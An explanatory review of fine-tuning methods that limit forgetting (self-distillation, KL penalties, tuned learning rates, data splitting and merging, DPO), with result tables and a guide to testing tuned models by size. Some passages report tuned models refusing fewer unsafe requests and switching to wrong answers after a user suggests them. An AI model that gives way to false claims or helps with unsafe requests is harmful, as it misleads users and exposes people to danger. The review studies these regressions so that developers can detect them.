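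*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the many developers who have example responses but no reward for reinforcement learning. It uses one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also sees an example response in its prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of the student's answer. On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant solved 42% of problems without the example and all of them with it. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for the teacher, rather than the trained student, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

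### Keeping the old probabilities

Another method also goes by the name self-distillation, but it trains on the supplied responses. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first train the model briefly on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format, and save a snapshot. They then continue with this loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ · KL(snapshot ‖ model)

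The second term penalises the model for moving away from the snapshot's probabilities. λ was set to 1, and both distributions were sharpened before they were compared.

The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 8,000 known facts and 8,000 that were new to the model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With self-distillation, the drop was about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

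The researchers taught the model 10,000 invented places, such as a city called Bergadena in Greece. They then measured how far its internal states for real places had drifted, using one minus the cosine similarity between the states before and after training. Learning the question format alone caused a drift of about 5%. The drift grew to about 11% under SFT but stayed near 5% under self-distillation. It also stayed near 5% under SFT when the invented places had random codes for names.

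Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but training on a million about places with random codes for names lowered it by at most 4. This suggests that new facts damage old ones mainly when the names are similar. A simple shortage of space, one of the proposed reasons why small models change more, does not easily explain the difference.

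The benefit carried over to ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 general examples, the model's AlpacaEval score and its accuracy on known facts were as follows:

| Version | AlpacaEval | Known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| SFT on attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The method in the last row freezes the rest of the network. It needs less computation than self-distillation, which has to compute the snapshot's probabilities as well. In the earlier experiment, a model trained this way learned only 1% of the new facts, so the method suits developers who want to change how a model answers without teaching it anything new.

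### A lower learning rate

A developer may be able to reduce unintended changes by choosing the settings for SFT differently, without a new method. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that SFT looks bad in these comparisons because researchers choose its settings only by the score on the new task. They instead chose settings by the gain on the new task minus the average loss on nine older abilities. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percentage points. Here self-distillation means the version in which the model writes its own answers.

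| New task | Method | Gain | Loss on older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On chemistry and tool use, SFT with well-chosen settings was about as good as self-distillation. Picking the settings with the highest chemistry score would have raised SFT's chemistry score by another 2.2 points but lowered its performance elsewhere by 7.1 points. Self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam and was less sensitive to the choice of settings.

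The chemistry result is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, which reported substantial losses from SFT on the same set of questions and the same family of models. It weakens the claim that learning through SFT requires forgetting, but it is consistent with the link between forgetting and KL divergence, since a low learning rate may be another way to stay close to the starting model. The main findings also held at 14 billion parameters.

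To find good settings quickly, Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with a small batch size and a moderate learning rate, then lowering the rate if older abilities fall by more than 2 points and raising it otherwise. This search took four training runs per task instead of 21 and found the best settings for two of the three tasks. Using only three of the nine tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as using all nine.

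### Splitting the training data

The methods so far limit how much a model changes, but another approach is to stop it from learning the peculiarities of its training data. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Disperse-Then-Merge*, found signs of such learning when they tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 326,000 instruction examples. Early in training, the loss fell about equally on the training examples and on held-out examples. By the end, it was falling nearly 20 times as fast on the training examples, so the model was mostly learning things that didn't carry over to other examples.

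Their remedy is to divide the examples at random into four parts, tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and average the four sets of weights. Averaging should weaken patterns that only one copy learned and preserve those that all four learned. The merged model averaged 34.5 across nine tests, compared with 32.9 after ordinary tuning and 30.1 for the base model. Filtering out weak examples gave 32.5, and mixing in pretraining text gave 32.7. Averaging models that had each trained on all the data gave only 32.6, so splitting the data does seem to matter. But each copy also received only a quarter of the training, which may explain part of the gain.

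Ordinary tuning had already improved on the base model in all of these tests, so the method increased an existing gain rather than reversing a loss. It is also unlikely to remove a verbal habit, because a random split puts a common pattern into all four parts, and averaging would keep it. Splitting the data by source might work better for habits that come from one source, but this experiment didn't test that. If developers know which habit they want to remove, they can filter the data, as OpenAI did to reduce mentions of goblins.

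### When staying close is the wrong goal

A method that prevents unwanted changes can also prevent wanted ones. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained three models on news published after their original training data ended (*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*). After SFT, the models correctly answered 36 to 48% of test questions. After self-distillation on their own answers, they correctly answered only 6 to 10%. Self-distillation also preserved older abilities best, but mostly because the models had learned so little.

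The likely reason is that a model that knows nothing about an event writes a wrong answer, and the teacher's guidance on how to continue it isn't much use. The method's inventors had reported good results with new facts about natural disasters in 2025. Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, so tuning it separately for each one might narrow the gap.

Their own variant keeps the teacher but applies it to the supplied response. It taught the models 38 to 46% of the news and usually preserved older abilities slightly better than SFT. It also left more probability on alternative wordings, which might help preserve variety.

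They also tried ordinary SFT with an added penalty for moving away from the base model. At a weight of 0.1 the penalty made little difference, and from 0.3 upwards the model learned much less. The similar penalty used by Kaplan and colleagues didn't have this effect, perhaps because their snapshot had already learned the question format.

The same problem applies to behaviour. If a base model readily helps with dangerous requests, a developer wants the tuned model to behave differently.

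No method has worked for every ability. Thede and colleagues tried weight averaging and LoRA on medium-sized assistants from three families, and both reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain on legal tasks. Replacing the legal examples with general ones made the models better at keeping to required output formats, but they got slightly worse at mathematics and reasoning and refused fewer unsafe requests.

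Adding DPO after instruction tuning was more promising. In the Llama models, it cut the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7% and turned a 14.1% loss in how fully they covered a question into a 4.8% gain. Some losses remained, especially in keeping track of long conversations.

Most of these studies scored models on standard tests, so it is unclear how well the methods would prevent overused words or a loss of variety.

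### A guide by model size

Model size is a poor predictor of how much a model will change, but it helps in deciding what to test first. The boundaries in this table are approximate.

| Parameters | When to compare the model before and after tuning | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | After every tuning run, even if a larger model passed with the same recipe | Giving in to false claims, stereotyped answers, mathematics, output format |
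| Over 4 and up to 14 billion | When the data, recipe or model family changes | Mathematics with and without worked examples, giving in to false claims, infilling if the model will be used in a code editor |
| Over 14 billion | When the data, recipe or model family changes, without relying on a small pilot | Other languages, reading questions with worked examples, moral judgements |

The first row is the strictest because tuning weakened resistance to false claims mostly in small models, and made some of them give more stereotyped answers. Thede and colleagues also found that formatting problems and refusals to answer incomplete requests mainly affected small and medium models.

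Testing a small model separately is especially important if the only favourable evidence comes from a larger version, or if its developer pre-trained it on thousands of tokens per parameter. Light tuning is less worrying. Qwen assistants of 7 to 32 billion parameters forgot little when developers trained them on small sets of reasoning problems, and the larger ones forgot slightly less. Someone who can't get the base model can compare a new release with the previous one, but this will miss any changes present in both.

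The three tests from Joshi and colleagues are a reasonable first check at any model size. The mathematics and refusal tests should use written answers, because most of the losses in that study appeared in generated text, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. About 500 questions are enough to detect a moderate change. For example, if tuning makes 40 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct, the score falls by 4 percentage points and McNemar's test gives a χ² of 6.0, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

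To test responses to false claims, the tester should choose questions that both versions of the model answer correctly, then suggest a wrong answer to each question. The tester should make the suggestion before the model answers in half the runs and afterwards in the other half, because several models that answered correctly despite an early suggestion switched to the wrong answer after a late one.
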